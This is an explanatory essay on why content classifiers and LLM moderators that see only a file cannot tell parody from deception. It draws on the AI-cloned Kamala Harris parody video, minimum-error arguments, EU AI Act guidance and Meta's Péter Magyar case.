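# Can content classifiers tell parody from deception when the content is identical?

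## How the same file can be parody in one post and deception in another

Many rules for online content, and many AI companies' rules for their own tools, forbid deception but allow parody. The same video can be used for either. Christopher Kohls, a conservative American commentator who posts as "Mr Reagan", published such a video on YouTube and X on 26 July 2024. The dispute that followed produced an unusually full record of what accompanied each version and how widely it spread.

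Kamala Harris, then US vice president and the likely Democratic presidential candidate, had released her first campaign advertisement the day before. Kohls kept much of its footage and its "Harris for President" branding, added genuine older clips of her, and replaced the voice-over with an AI imitation of her voice, as ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice* describes. He also removed the pictures of Donald Trump and JD Vance and added some of Joe Biden, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X's policies*. In the new voice-over, "Harris" calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and admits she does not know "the first thing about running the country".

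Kohls labeled the video a parody from the start. His caption on X was "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", according to Payne's (2024) Lead Stories fact check, *Video Is NOT Real Campaign Ad Using Kamala Harris' Voice, It's Deepfake*. On YouTube the title was "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY", and the page also carried a notice that "sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated". Both the title and the notice appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), one of several rulings in lawsuits over the video. "PARODY" is a satire label, a notice that the content is meant as satire or parody. The other is an AI label, a notice that someone made or altered the content with AI, whatever the purpose, so a forger could truthfully attach one to a forgery.

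Neither notice was in the video, so anyone who copied the file left both behind. Kohls's lawyers, Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026), acknowledge in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* that the word "parody" appeared only in the title. They had a reason to stress this, since they were arguing that a ban on realistic fakes could apply to their client's post, but The New York Times had already reported the same about the version on X.

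About eight hours after Kohls posted, Elon Musk, the owner of X, put the video on his own account with only the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. The Detroit television station WXYZ pointed out at the time that he had not used the retweet function, which would have included Kohls's text. Users who knew the platform could click through from Musk's post to Kohls's and find the notice there, Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*, but Musk's caption didn't suggest doing so. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, then retweeted Musk's post rather than Kohls's, according to her lawyers, Seaton, Dickey and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson*, which left her followers two steps away from the word "parody". Late on Sunday 28 July, Musk made clear that the video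 was satire and pinned Kohls's post to his profile.

By Monday, the unmarked post had far more views than the marked one. The news site Quartz reported 14.4 million views on X for Kohls's marked post and almost 130 million for Musk's unmarked one, so roughly nine in ten of their combined views came without a parody notice on the screen. These are X's own counts, and one person can account for several views. They also leave out YouTube and the many further reposts. An appeals court later put the number of retweets at over 240,000, in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes.

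No one knows how many of those viewers thought the voice was really Harris's. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that "most people won't believe it is VP Harris' voice", but Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the same reporter that "most people will believe it to be real". Neither cited a survey. The newsletter Indicator agreed with Farid and doubted a warning label would have helped anyone credulous enough to be fooled.

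### Artifact and context

The artifact is the file or text itself, which here is just under two minutes of pictures and sound. Context is everything else about a post, including the caption, the account, the venue, the audience, the timing and earlier posts. The word "PARODY" above Kohls's video is context, as is his record of putting that word in his titles, which the Minnesota court noted. An account's record is only a clue, since during the same campaign Kohls left the word off a fictitious Biden advertisement, as his lawyers acknowledge (Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839*, a filing in a separate California case).

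Parody is imitation that its maker wants people to recognise as imitation, usually in order to mock or comment. Kohls's original post, for example, copies the form of a campaign advertisement to ridicule the candidate, and its title makes clear that it is a parody. Satire is the broader category of humorous criticism, and it need not imitate its target. The Babylon Bee, a website with the motto "Fake news you can trust", once ran the headline "Twitter Shuts Down Entire Network to Slow Spread Of Negative Biden News". The article mocks Twitter without trying to copy its voice.

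Deception is presenting an artifact so that viewers believe something is real when the presenter knows it is not. Someone who knows where Kohls's file came from and sends it to voters as a leaked Harris advertisement deceives them. Donald Trump, however, retweeted the Babylon Bee's Twitter story because he took it for news, according to Chavez-Ochoa and colleagues. If so, he spread a falsehood but deceived nobody in this sense, because he did not know it was false. A follower who believed him was still as wrong as one who had been deceived.

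Musk's post is harder to classify. Two days later he called the video satire, and Kohls maintained that it was obviously parody with or without a label. Critics, including Senator Amy Klobuchar, thought the post broke X's rule against misleading media. Whether it was deception depends on what Musk expected his audience to think, and the caption reveals little about that. Whatever he expected, the new context could change what a sensible viewer would believe about the same video, which is enough to make classification difficult. The Minnesota court reasoned this way, treating Kohls's labeled post as parody while finding that a reasonable person could take Franson's unlabeled repost as real.

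### Poe's law

Internet users call part of this problem Poe's law, which holds that without a clear sign of the author's intent, some readers will take a parody of an extreme view for a sincere expression of it. The law comes from an August 2005 argument about creationism on a Christian discussion forum. One user told another that it was good he had added a winking face, because readers might otherwise think he was serious. A user named Nathan Poe replied that without a wink or some other blatant sign of humour, some reader would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. Others soon extended the remark to extreme views of any kind.

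The advice behind Poe's law is older than the adage itself. In 1983 Jerry Schwarz warned users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, that people would take unmarked satire seriously however obvious the joke seemed to its author. Poe's law isn't based on any measurement of how many readers make this mistake. It could be one in three or one in ten thousand, and a rule-maker would treat those cases very differently.

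Still, it identifies what Kohls's post had and Musk's lacked. It also fits Weissman's view that people would be fooled because the lines matched things Harris's opponents had long said about her. A parody that exaggerates what its audience already believes may not look exaggerated to them. The same ambiguity helps people who are not joking. They can post a sincere extremist message or a plain lie, then claim it was ironic when they are criticized.

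### Content classifiers and LLM moderators

Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so software makes or prepares most of these decisions. One such tool is a content classifier, a model trained to assign content a category or score. Its developers collect many examples, have people label each one, for instance as breaking a rule or not, and adjust the model until its outputs agree with the labels. For a new post, the model might return 0.83 as its estimate of the probability that the post breaks the rule. The operator decides which scores trigger which actions. For example, the system might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a person.

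A deepfake detector is a classifier of this type that estimates only whether a file is AI-generated. Payne ran the Harris clip through five audio detectors hosted by the University at Buffalo, and all five rated it as likely AI-generated. They were right, and the result would be the same for Kohls's post and Musk's because the detectors score only the file, not the caption.

An LLM moderator is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that applies a policy written in ordinary prose. The operator gives it the policy and a piece of content and asks for a decision, often with reasons. The operator can change the rule by rewriting the policy, whereas a classifier would usually need further training on new examples. The policy can include an exception that allows otherwise forbidden content because of its purpose, label or context. For example, the policy could be "Remove realistic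 fake recordings of candidates, except parody that viewers will recognise as parody."

The model has only the input the operator gives it. If that is just a transcript of the Harris voice-over, the model has no more information about the caption than the audio detectors had. A developer can also build a classifier that takes the caption and the account's history as inputs alongside the file. Choosing between the model and a classifier therefore doesn't determine how much context the decision will be based on.

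### Three points of decision

That depends a good deal on when an operator runs the system. Either kind can run when someone asks a generator for content, when someone uploads a file, or after the file has spread.

When a tool generates a file, there is no post yet. The company behind the tool has the request, any files the user supplied, the output, and perhaps the user's earlier requests. The user may state a purpose, but the company can rarely check it. The company also has no title or audience to consider and no way to foresee reposts. Suppose a voice-cloning service had received Kohls's script. The lines are very odd for a candidate to say about herself, which hints at parody, but the service might never have handled the campaign footage or learned what Kohls would call the video. Even Kohls could not have told it how Musk would share the video. Farid still placed some of the responsibility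 on companies that offer voice-cloning tools, saying they should do more to keep people from using them to harm others or democracy.

At upload, a platform has the file, the title, the caption, the account and its history, and anything the uploader declares. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic content that they have meaningfully altered or generated, according to a check of the Harris video by ABC10 (2024), a Sacramento television station. The platform does not yet know how people will receive the post or where they will repost it.

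When someone reposts a file, whether it is parody or deception has to be judged again. When Musk reposted the video, X had a new caption, a new account with a far larger audience, and a link from the video back to its source. X could in principle have traced the clip to a post marked "PARODY", while a person scrolling past saw a laughing emoji. A platform can therefore have context that a viewer doesn't see. Its records help to establish who made a file and what they meant by it, but whether viewers are likely to recognise the imitation depends on what they see.

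A decision made after a file has spread can draw on the most evidence, including view counts, replies, complaints, fact checks and users' own corrections, but it comes too late for most of the audience. X's policy exempted satire as long as it did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media", which a platform can observe only after people have watched. Even then, the evidence may conflict. Over that weekend, some participants in Community Notes, the scheme through which X's users write and rate corrections to posts, proposed marking Musk's post as manipulated. In a note of 28 July, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), a user argued instead that any viewer could easily see the video was a parody. Musk's post still had no label on Monday morning, according to Quartz, and by then it had almost all of the 130 million views that news reports later cited.

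Two errors are possible at each of these points. A false removal occurs when an operator blocks, removes or refuses to generate permitted parody. Under a rule that allows parody, YouTube would have made this error if it had taken down Kohls's marked video as a fake Harris advertisement. A missed deception occurs when an operator allows deceptive content, often because it passes as parody. A platform would make this error if it let someone circulate the same file as a genuine advertisement because its records listed the clip as a joke. Platforms can recognise copies of a file and treat them all alike, which takes little effort and is consistent. But when one copy is honest parody and another is deception, removing every copy produces a false removal, and leaving every copy up produces a missed deception.

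## What a classifier cannot learn from the file alone

A more accurate classifier would not remove that choice if it still received only the file. The argument is short:

1. A classifier's output depends only on its input.
2. An honest parody post and a deceptive repost can contain the same file, so a classifier that receives only the file receives the same input both times.
3. Under a rule that allows parody and forbids deception, the correct decision is to allow one post and block the other.
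4. The classifier therefore gets at least one of them wrong.

Two such posts form a matched pair, in which the same file appears in different contexts that call for different decisions. A larger model or better training data would not help, and a human moderator who saw only the file would do no better. The problem also arises outside parody. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated protest scene, which may be harmless beside accurate information but harmful under a caption that assigns it to a different event.

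Some systems, including many LLM moderators, can give different answers to the same input, but this randomness doesn't help them tell parody from deception. Suppose the same file appears in one parody post and one deceptive post, and a system blocks each post independently with probability q. It wrongly blocks the parody with probability q and wrongly allows the deception with probability 1 − q, so it makes one error on average for any value of q. Its chance of getting both posts right is highest when q is 1/2, and even then it is only one in four.

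A classifier that sees only the file can still estimate how likely a copy is to be deceptive. If one in ten copies of a clip is deceptive, a score of 0.1 for every copy gives the correct probability. But the operator has to decide how to handle each copy, and can't use a score that is the same for all of them to tell which ones are deceptive.

### The minimum error

If a share p of a file's posts are deceptive, allowing every copy is wrong for p of the posts and blocking every copy is wrong for 1 − p. The lowest achievable error rate is the smaller of the two, min(p, 1 − p). It peaks at 50%, when parody and deception are equally common, and is zero only when everyone uses the file the same way.

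The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given problem with given inputs. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) illustrates it with a photograph that looks like a cat but might show a dog from behind. Nobody can be sure of the right label without knowing how the picture was taken.

The lowest error rate a classifier can reach across a whole platform is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all files, weighted by how often each appears, where p is the share of a file's uses that are parody. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses this formula for two-class problems. Most files probably add almost nothing to the average, since people rarely post the same holiday photograph as both parody and forgery. A classifier can therefore score well on a large mixed collection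 and still be unable to tell parody from deception in the few clips that people use both ways.

Adding context splits a file's posts into groups, such as those with a satire label and those without. If P(c) is the share of posts with context c, and p_c is the deceptive share among them, then

minimum error = Σ P(c) × min(p_c, 1 − p_c),

with the sum running over all the contexts. This can't exceed the file-only figure, because an operator can always ignore the context and treat every group alike. It falls only if the better decision differs between groups, that is, if parody is the majority in some and deception in others.

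### Searle on fiction and pretending

John Searle (1975) reached a similar conclusion about written fiction in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, where he compared a New York Times report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel. Both use words in their ordinary meanings, but the reporter commits herself to the truth of her sentences, must be able to give evidence for them, and lies if she doesn't believe them. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments when she writes that a lieutenant pottered in a Dublin garden, because she is only pretending to assert it.

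Searle distinguishes pretending in order to deceive, as when a man imitates Nixon to get past the Secret Service, from pretending as a performance with no intent to deceive, as when he imitates Nixon in charades. The impression could be the same in both cases. Searle concludes that the author's intention identifies a work as fiction, and that "no textual property, syntactical or semantic" does. He adds that fiction would look like plain lying to someone who didn't know its conventions.

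Software nevertheless detects fiction fairly well. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) trained classifiers on how often texts use broad types of word, such as perception verbs and nouns for body parts. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of fiction found with the share of "fiction" verdicts that were right, ranged from 0.89 for historical books to 0.99 for folk tales and fan fiction. These results are strong evidence that fiction has a typical style.

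It doesn't refute Searle, whose claim is about what makes a text fiction. Piper and Zhou also had GPT-4 write 100 made-up stories with many historical dates, social groups in place of individual characters, and no descriptions of bodies. A model trained on contemporary books classified none of them as fiction. One trained with folk tales classified 99.5% correctly, so the stories had detectable features, but the training examples determined which features the model used. A typical style is a clue to whether a text is fiction, but writers can avoid or imitate it.

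In *Fact from Fiction*, Feldkamp, Lassche and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to pick out serialized novels from the surrounding news in Danish newspapers from 1818 to 1848, with an F1 of up to 0.91. The classifier learned from the words of the articles, but annotators had used context to label them, either matching them to known serials or checking the scanned page to see how the newspaper had presented them.

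Searle's test, which depends on what the author intended when writing, needs a small extension to cover reposts. A moderation rule has to depend on what each poster is doing with the file, which someone else may have made.

### Ten thousand copies of one clip

Suppose users post the same clip 10,000 times, 9,000 times as parody and 1,000 times to deceive. For a real clip, an operator would rarely know this split. Allowing every copy would miss 1,000 deceptions, while blocking every copy would wrongly remove 9,000 parodies. The lowest possible error rate from the file alone is therefore 10%, and an operator that only wants to minimize errors will allow every copy.

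Few operators would consider missing a deception and removing a parody equally bad. Blocking a group of identical posts is justified when a missed deception is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false removal, where p is the share of the posts that are deceptive. Here the threshold is 9, so an operator that thinks a missed deception is five times as bad should still leave every copy up. If deceptive copies typically draw ten times the audience, however, the operator may well decide that missing one is more than nine times as bad.

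Now suppose that 80% of the parody posts and 5% of the deceptive ones carry a satire label. The labeled group contains 7,200 parodies and 50 deceptions. The unlabeled group contains 1,800 parodies and 950 deceptions, so 34.5% of its 2,750 posts are deceptive. Blocking the unlabeled group is now justified if a missed deception does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a false removal (1,800 divided by 950). Blocking the labeled group as well would be justified only if a missed deception did more than 144 times as much harm.

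| Policy | Missed deceptions | False removals | Total cost if a missed deception counts as 5 false removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every copy | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Block every copy | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Block unlabeled copies; 5% of deceivers label | 50 | 1,800 | 2,050 |
| Block unlabeled copies; 80% of deceivers label | 800 | 1,800 | 5,800 |

The label has not reduced the minimum error. Parody is still the majority in both the labeled and unlabeled groups, so allowing everything still makes the fewest mistakes, 1,000. The label helps only when the operator weights the two errors differently. If allowing a deception counts five times as much as blocking a parody, the lowest weighted error falls from 5,000 to 2,050. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether context is useful. If 95% of parodists used the label, the minimum error would also fall, to 5%, because only 450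 unlabeled parodies would remain beside the 950 unlabeled deceptions.

All of this depends on deceivers leaving the label off. If they use it as often as parodists do, at 80%, then 10% of posts are deceptive in both the labeled and unlabeled groups, the threshold is 9 in each, and the label doesn't help the operator tell deception from parody. Blocking unlabeled copies then does more harm than allowing everything, as the last row shows. At a ratio of 5, blocking them stops reducing total harm once 64% of deceptive posts carry the label.

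Deceivers have a reason to copy a parody label if it guarantees an exemption, because typing "parody" above a video takes almost no effort. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models users who gain by pushing a post toward a popular trend but lose something by changing what they first meant to say. If the filter would block a user's preferred version, the user may publish the nearest version that passes. Viewers who notice a parody label are harder to fool, but a deceiver can largely avoid this problem by using a hashtag that the classifier reads and most viewers skip.

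A platform could try to deter false satire labels by penalizing them. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a formal model of AI labels in which creators who fail to disclose their use of AI risk a penalty if the platform detects it. Detection in that model is imperfect, but it concerns how someone made the file. To penalize a false satire label, the platform would have to establish the poster's purpose, which is what it wanted to learn from the label.

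### When the copies are not quite identical

The argument assumes identical inputs, but two uploads of a clip rarely match exactly. People trim the ending, crop the frame, add a border or record the screen, so a classifier could in principle give each version a different answer.

This helps when the differences are related to purpose. If a satirist puts "PARODY" across the picture and a forger crops it out, a classifier can learn to detect the mark. But a forger who finds an unmarked parody, such as Kohls's video, doesn't need to change anything.

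Other differences are incidental, and relying on them is risky. If compressing a video twice changes the classifier's decision, anyone can change it. Operators therefore usually want robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the decision. Zhang and Sun prove that requiring robustness never lowers the minimum error and can raise it. A robust classifier must give each input the same label as its near neighbours, so when a parody and a deceptive version are close together, it must get something wrong, even if it could have told the two originals apart.

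The effect can be substantial. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and Sun calculated that a classifier could get at most 67.49% of the images right with guaranteed robustness. The best existing method had reached 62.84%. Those percentages don't apply to parody videos, but the theorem applies to any classification problem. Small differences between a parody and a deceptive near-copy therefore help a classifier less than they seem to, unless viewers would notice them too.

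### Giving the classifier more context

It makes sense to judge more than the file alone, and the worked example shows how much even one imperfect clue can help. But someone has to collect the context. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), one interviewee who works in moderation described struggling to apply even a solid policy because "there's so much missing context". Some of it was inaccessible, and gathering the rest took time when decisions had to be quick. Review tools may not show everything relevant, and a moderator who spends longer on a hard case may miss the performance targets.

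Context can also mislead a classifier. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model scores a text on 19 features, including irony, and a statistical model turns the scores into a risk of viral misinformation. The language model gets no information about the source, because earlier research found that models judge texts with a systematic bias when they are told the source. A Babylon Bee article and the same words on a fake news site would therefore be identical inputs. A high irony score makes the tool advise more caution, and for texts of up to 80 words, irony is also an input to the risk score.

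Even a complete record of a post wouldn't contain the poster's purpose. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), which concerns hidden intent on a social network for AI agents, makes the general point that moderators must infer intent from behaviour because they can't observe it. Two people could post the same clip with the same caption from similar accounts, one as a joke and the other to deceive voters. The four-step argument applies again, with "file and context" in place of "file". Each useful addition to the input makes such pairs rarer, but an operator has to decide when the benefit of adding more no longer justifies the extra time, loss of privacy or bias.

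### Judging the effect instead of the purpose

A rule could depend on whether viewers take the clip for real, rather than on its purpose. An operator could then test a post by surveying viewers instead of guessing what anyone intended. The rule would also cover people who mistake a parody for news and share it, as Trump reportedly did with the Babylon Bee story, even though they deceive nobody in the strict sense.

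But what viewers believe also depends on the caption, so the same file can still require different decisions. The Minnesota court viewed Kohls's post and Franson's repost differently for this reason. The file would be enough to decide only if the rule were based on what viewers would believe if they saw the clip with nothing around it. Every copy would then have the same correct answer, so it would no longer be impossible to classify the clip from the file alone.

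The errors would disappear because the rule would no longer protect some of the parody. If the clip in the example is convincing on its own, the operator must remove all 10,000 copies, including 7,200 parodies with honest labels. Those removals no longer count as errors, but the satirists lose just as much. If most viewers would see through the clip, all the copies stay up, including the 1,000 that people posted to deceive the remaining viewers.

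### Blocking, flagging and the viewer's response

Besides allowing or blocking a post, the operator could attach a notice, such as an AI label, and let viewers decide what to do with it. A good file-only classifier can correctly put that label on every copy of the Harris video without knowing which posts are parody, because the label describes only the file.

In *Robust Content Moderation*, the economists Kominers and Shapiro (2024) study this limit on a moderator's power. In their model, a sender transmits a signal about some fact, a moderator passes it on, blocks it, flags it or changes it, and a receiver decides how to act. The moderator may know the truth, so the limit doesn't come from a lack of context. Kominers and Shapiro prove that the moderator can change the outcome in a way the receiver cannot undo only by removing information.

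Removing information has the same drawback as blocking every copy. In the paper's example, the same instructions serve equally well for building a bomb and for making a harmless fertilizer, so a moderator who erases them prevents the bomb but loses the fertilizer. A clip that serves both satirists and forgers presents a similar choice, but the parallel is loose because the instructions are true, while the Harris clip reveals nothing about what Harris said. In the model, blocking a falsehood from which nobody could infer anything true removes no information, so it can't guarantee a different outcome. For example, a viewer determined to think the worst of Harris can do so without the video.

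A flag leaves the parody up, but it depends on viewers trusting the platform. In another of Kominers and Shapiro's examples, a platform correctly flags a false claim about vaccine safety, and a receiver who thinks the platform is confused or biased ignores the flag. Even an operator that had identified every deceptive copy of the clip would face this problem if it only flagged them. However, the theorem's standard is demanding, because a policy fails if even one possible way of responding would undo it. The theorem can't be used to predict how many people will respond that way, and Kominers and Shapiro cite survey experiments in which flags made people less inclined to believe false statements, including people with relatively little trust in fact-checkers.

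## Writing an exception that turns on purpose, context or a label

Whether an operator blocks fakes or flags them, its rule has to state which ones are exempt as parody. Suppose the rule forbids realistic fake recordings of political candidates. The operator could exempt recordings that the poster means as humour or comment, that viewers will recognise as fake, or that carry a parody notice. The choice doesn't affect a video that meets all three conditions. It matters in disputed cases, because each exemption requires the moderator to look for a different fact, and different people could fake the evidence for it.

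California's AB 2839 combined all three. Enacted in September 2024 in response to Kohls's Harris videos and other deepfakes, it penalised people who distributed fakes of candidates "with malice", a test of purpose. It covered only content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be authentic, a test of audience. It also exempted parody that carried a disclosure in letters at least as large as any others on the screen. A federal judge blocked the law about two weeks later, agreeing with Kohls in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that the law relied on "various subjective terms and awkwardly-phrased mens rea" (mens rea is the legal term for a state of mind). The judge thought a labelling requirement could be constitutional if it was narrow enough, but that California's probably wasn't.

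### What the poster meant

A rule about purpose has to specify whose purpose counts. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (2024) lists the creator, the poster, the sharer and people who amplify or promote the content, and each can have a different intent. The exception has to depend on the intent of the person whose post the moderator is judging. Otherwise, Kohls's intent would also exempt a forger's copy of his video.

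The rule also has to define intent to deceive. Someone may post a fake advertisement as a joke while knowing that some followers will believe it. The poster's purpose isn't to deceive them, so the post breaks the rule only if knowing that they will be deceived counts as intent. Political satire is also hard to classify, because satirists often want to change votes as well as amuse people. *Moderation by Interrogation* sorts posts into five kinds of intent, of which only "organic contribution" is benign by definition. A satirist who hopes to damage a candidate could fit that category or "narrative pushing", which counts as malicious. An exception for parody should make clear that a serious political aim doesn't disqualify a post.

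The poster supplies most of the evidence of purpose. Kohls said he meant the Harris video as parody, according to WKBW's *Man behind viral AI-generated Kamala Harris video tells Scripps News*, but he said so after the controversy had begun, and a forger would have said the same. The word "parody" in the title is better evidence because he typed it before anyone complained, though a forger who plans ahead can do that too. A long record of jokes is harder to fake because it takes years to build, but someone can buy or hijack an account that has one. Private messages might settle the question, but a platform's moderator usually can't order people to hand them over, as a court can.

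Since the evidence will often be inconclusive, the rule needs a default. Adding a test of intent "narrows the range of content subject to possible removal", according to *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, because the moderator must establish one more thing before acting. This is true if the moderator has to prove bad intent. If posters had to prove that they were joking, moderators would decide most doubtful cases against them and remove more parody.

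### What viewers will believe

The poster has less control over the evidence for an audience test. An operator can survey viewers or check whether people who reply to or share a recording treat it as real. Outsiders can still distort the replies and complaints. A candidate's supporters can report a harmless joke in large numbers, and a forger's friends can fill the replies with laughing emojis to make a fake look like a joke. An operator can avoid this by surveying people it chooses itself, but few posts would justify the expense.

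The result also depends on which viewers the rule protects. Suppose 100,000 people watch a clip, and 10,000 of them have little experience of AI video. The clip fools 30% of the inexperienced viewers and 1% of the others, so it fools 3,900 people, or 3.9% of the audience. A rule about the average viewer would exempt the clip, but a rule that protects inexperienced viewers as a group probably wouldn't. Both rules could use the phrase "viewers will recognise it as fake", so unless the rule-maker specifies which viewers count, each moderator has to decide.

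### How the European Commission defines a deepfake

The European Union faced these choices in its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for satire. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how to apply both duties. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mistakes about satire do less harm under this rule than under a removal rule, because a satirist who doesn't qualify for the lighter duty must give the standard notice but can still publish, unless another law forbids it.

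The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, things, places or events and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. For example, an AI video in which someone resembling a politician gives a speech is a deepfake, but an AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

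False appearance is an objective test, so content can meet it even if the person using the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The European Commission wants that person to consider how closely the content resembles its subject, what message it conveys, where it will appear, who is likely to see it and what they will expect. Photorealism makes content more likely to be a deepfake but isn't decisive. Cinema audiences don't expect every background to be genuine, so an AI-generated landscape may be acceptable in a feature film without disclosure, while the same landscape in a documentary could be a deepfake. A classifier that receives only the file can't apply this test.

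The Commission also rejects the "average" viewer as the standard for deepfakes, although it uses an average person to decide whether people will realise they are talking to a chatbot. Content that falsely appears authentic to children, older people or others with less digital experience may be a deepfake if they could foreseeably see it. The clip that fools 30% of inexperienced viewers would therefore probably be a deepfake, even though 96% of the whole audience recognises that it is fake.

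The rule limits which viewers the person using the AI must consider. Someone who shows a clip only to a website's subscribers can judge it by what those subscribers will think, and doesn't have to assume that one of them will copy it to the public internet. This is fair to the maker, who can't control every copy, but it also means that a clip can satisfy the rule when published and later fool people the maker had no duty to consider.

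### When satire is "evident"

Intention matters again once the content is a deepfake and its maker wants the lighter duty. The European Commission defines satirical works as those "intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures" through humour. In its examples, an AI-altered image of a politician qualifies if the scene is "clearly meant to criticise" the politician's policies in a humorous way. AI images of celebrities doing things they never did are excluded if they lack a satirical or similar purpose.

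But the intention must be evident to the people who see the work. The Commission says this condition needs a strict reading and excludes content whose nature is "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience". Relevant evidence includes irony or exaggeration, a venue associated with satire, and what the audience expects. Content sincerely meant as a joke therefore gets the standard notice if nobody recognises it as one.

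A forger could fake some of this evidence by exaggerating the content or posting it on a page with a comic name. But signs that make the satire evident to viewers also make the forgery less convincing. A private claim to have been joking doesn't, so an exception that requires evident satire is harder to abuse than one that depends only on purpose.

A work can falsely appear authentic and still be evidently satirical, for example when viewers understand the joke but not how the work was made. People watching a film with a digitally de-aged actor know that the story is fiction, yet may think they are seeing the actor's real face. A viewer might recognise a spoof campaign advertisement but take its cloned voice for the work of a human impressionist. The exception is harder to apply when a work counts as a deepfake because children exposed to it would believe all of it. The satire isn't evident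 to them, and the guidelines set no minimum share of viewers who must recognise it.

A further condition could exclude a lot of political satire. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the informative character "should always prevail", and the standard notice applies. This makes sense for a fake news bulletin with a few jokes in it, but political satire often conveys real information or a serious opinion about its target. In the separate rules on AI-generated text, the European Commission counts communicating opinions as informing the public. If "informative" meant the same for video, hardly any political satire would qualify for the lighter duty. The example of the politician mocked for his policies suggests a narrower meaning, but a satirist who mixes genuine clips into a spoof can't be sure where the boundary is.

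Even evident satire needs some disclosure of its AI origin, in a form that doesn't spoil the work. The person using the AI also makes the first assessment of whether the satire is evident. They know their intention better than anyone else, but are badly placed to judge whether the joke is obvious to strangers.

### Meta and the video of Péter Magyar

Purpose can also influence decisions under a rule that doesn't mention it. Meta's *Misinformation* policy lets the company put an informative label on photorealistic or realistic-sounding content that creates "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something important. Meta announced this threshold in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (April 2024). The labeling clause has no exception for satire, but jokes that nearly everyone recognises don't need one, because the threshold depends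 on the risk of deceiving the audience and they don't reach it.

On 4 November 2025, a Hungarian political page on Facebook posted an eight-second video in which Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, appeared to rage about automated campaign calls. The caption linked the video to a television interview he had walked out of in 2024. The post had over 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, more than 1,400 of them laughing faces. In just under three weeks, 209 users reported it. One report went to review, where an automated decision left the video up. The user who made that report appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board took the case in April 2026, after Magyar's party had won the election, and published these details in *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

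Meta told the Board that the video didn't merit a label, because the post appeared well before the April election and "seems intended for comedic effect", which made a particularly high risk of deception unlikely. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) repeats the argument about comedy. The company was treating the poster's apparent purpose as evidence of what viewers would believe.

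That is weak evidence, because much of an audience can take a joke seriously. The laughing reactions at least came from viewers, but people also laugh at genuine footage of a politician losing his temper. The 209 reports are no easier to interpret, since some users may have feared that other people would believe the video and some may just have disliked it. Nobody can tell from these figures how many viewers thought it was real.

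The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) objected to Meta's reasoning. It argued that comic intent should not affect labeling when viewers could reasonably take AI-generated content for real events. It pointed out that ridicule is an effective way to campaign and that a label doesn't ruin the joke. It wanted labels wherever there was a reasonable risk of materially deceiving a significant part of the public, whether or not an election was near. It thought the Magyar video met this standard because the images were realistic and people often scroll past posts quickly. But it also called the video a borderline case, since the gestures were exaggerated and the voice didn't resemble Magyar's.

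EFCSN also supplied context missing from the Board's announcement. It said the poster was István Szakács, an influencer associated with Megafon, a network that promotes the rival Fidesz party. It also said the video referred to a leak of personal data about 200,000 activists and supporters from an app run by Magyar's party, a leading news story that week. The leak strengthens the case that the video concerned something of public importance. The link to Megafon suggests a political aim, but it doesn't show that the comedy was a cover, because partisans can make sincere jokes.

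If the fact-checkers are right that a label leaves the joke intact, a labeling rule that ignores comic intent does satirists little harm. A removal rule that ignored intent would be much harsher, because an operator would have to take down an honest joke if it confused a minority of viewers. How strictly an exception is worded should therefore depend partly on what happens to content that doesn't qualify for it.

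The Board never decided whether Meta was right. The user deleted the post, and the Board ended its review on 12 May 2026. In other cases, it has found that Meta should have applied a high-risk label. In one, it also called for separate rules on AI-generated content and found a real danger that the video would mislead people about something important "at a critical time" (Oversight Board, 2026). In another, it emphasised the risk of deception during a significant public event. The Board considered timing in both decisions, which is closer to Meta's view than to the fact-checkers'.

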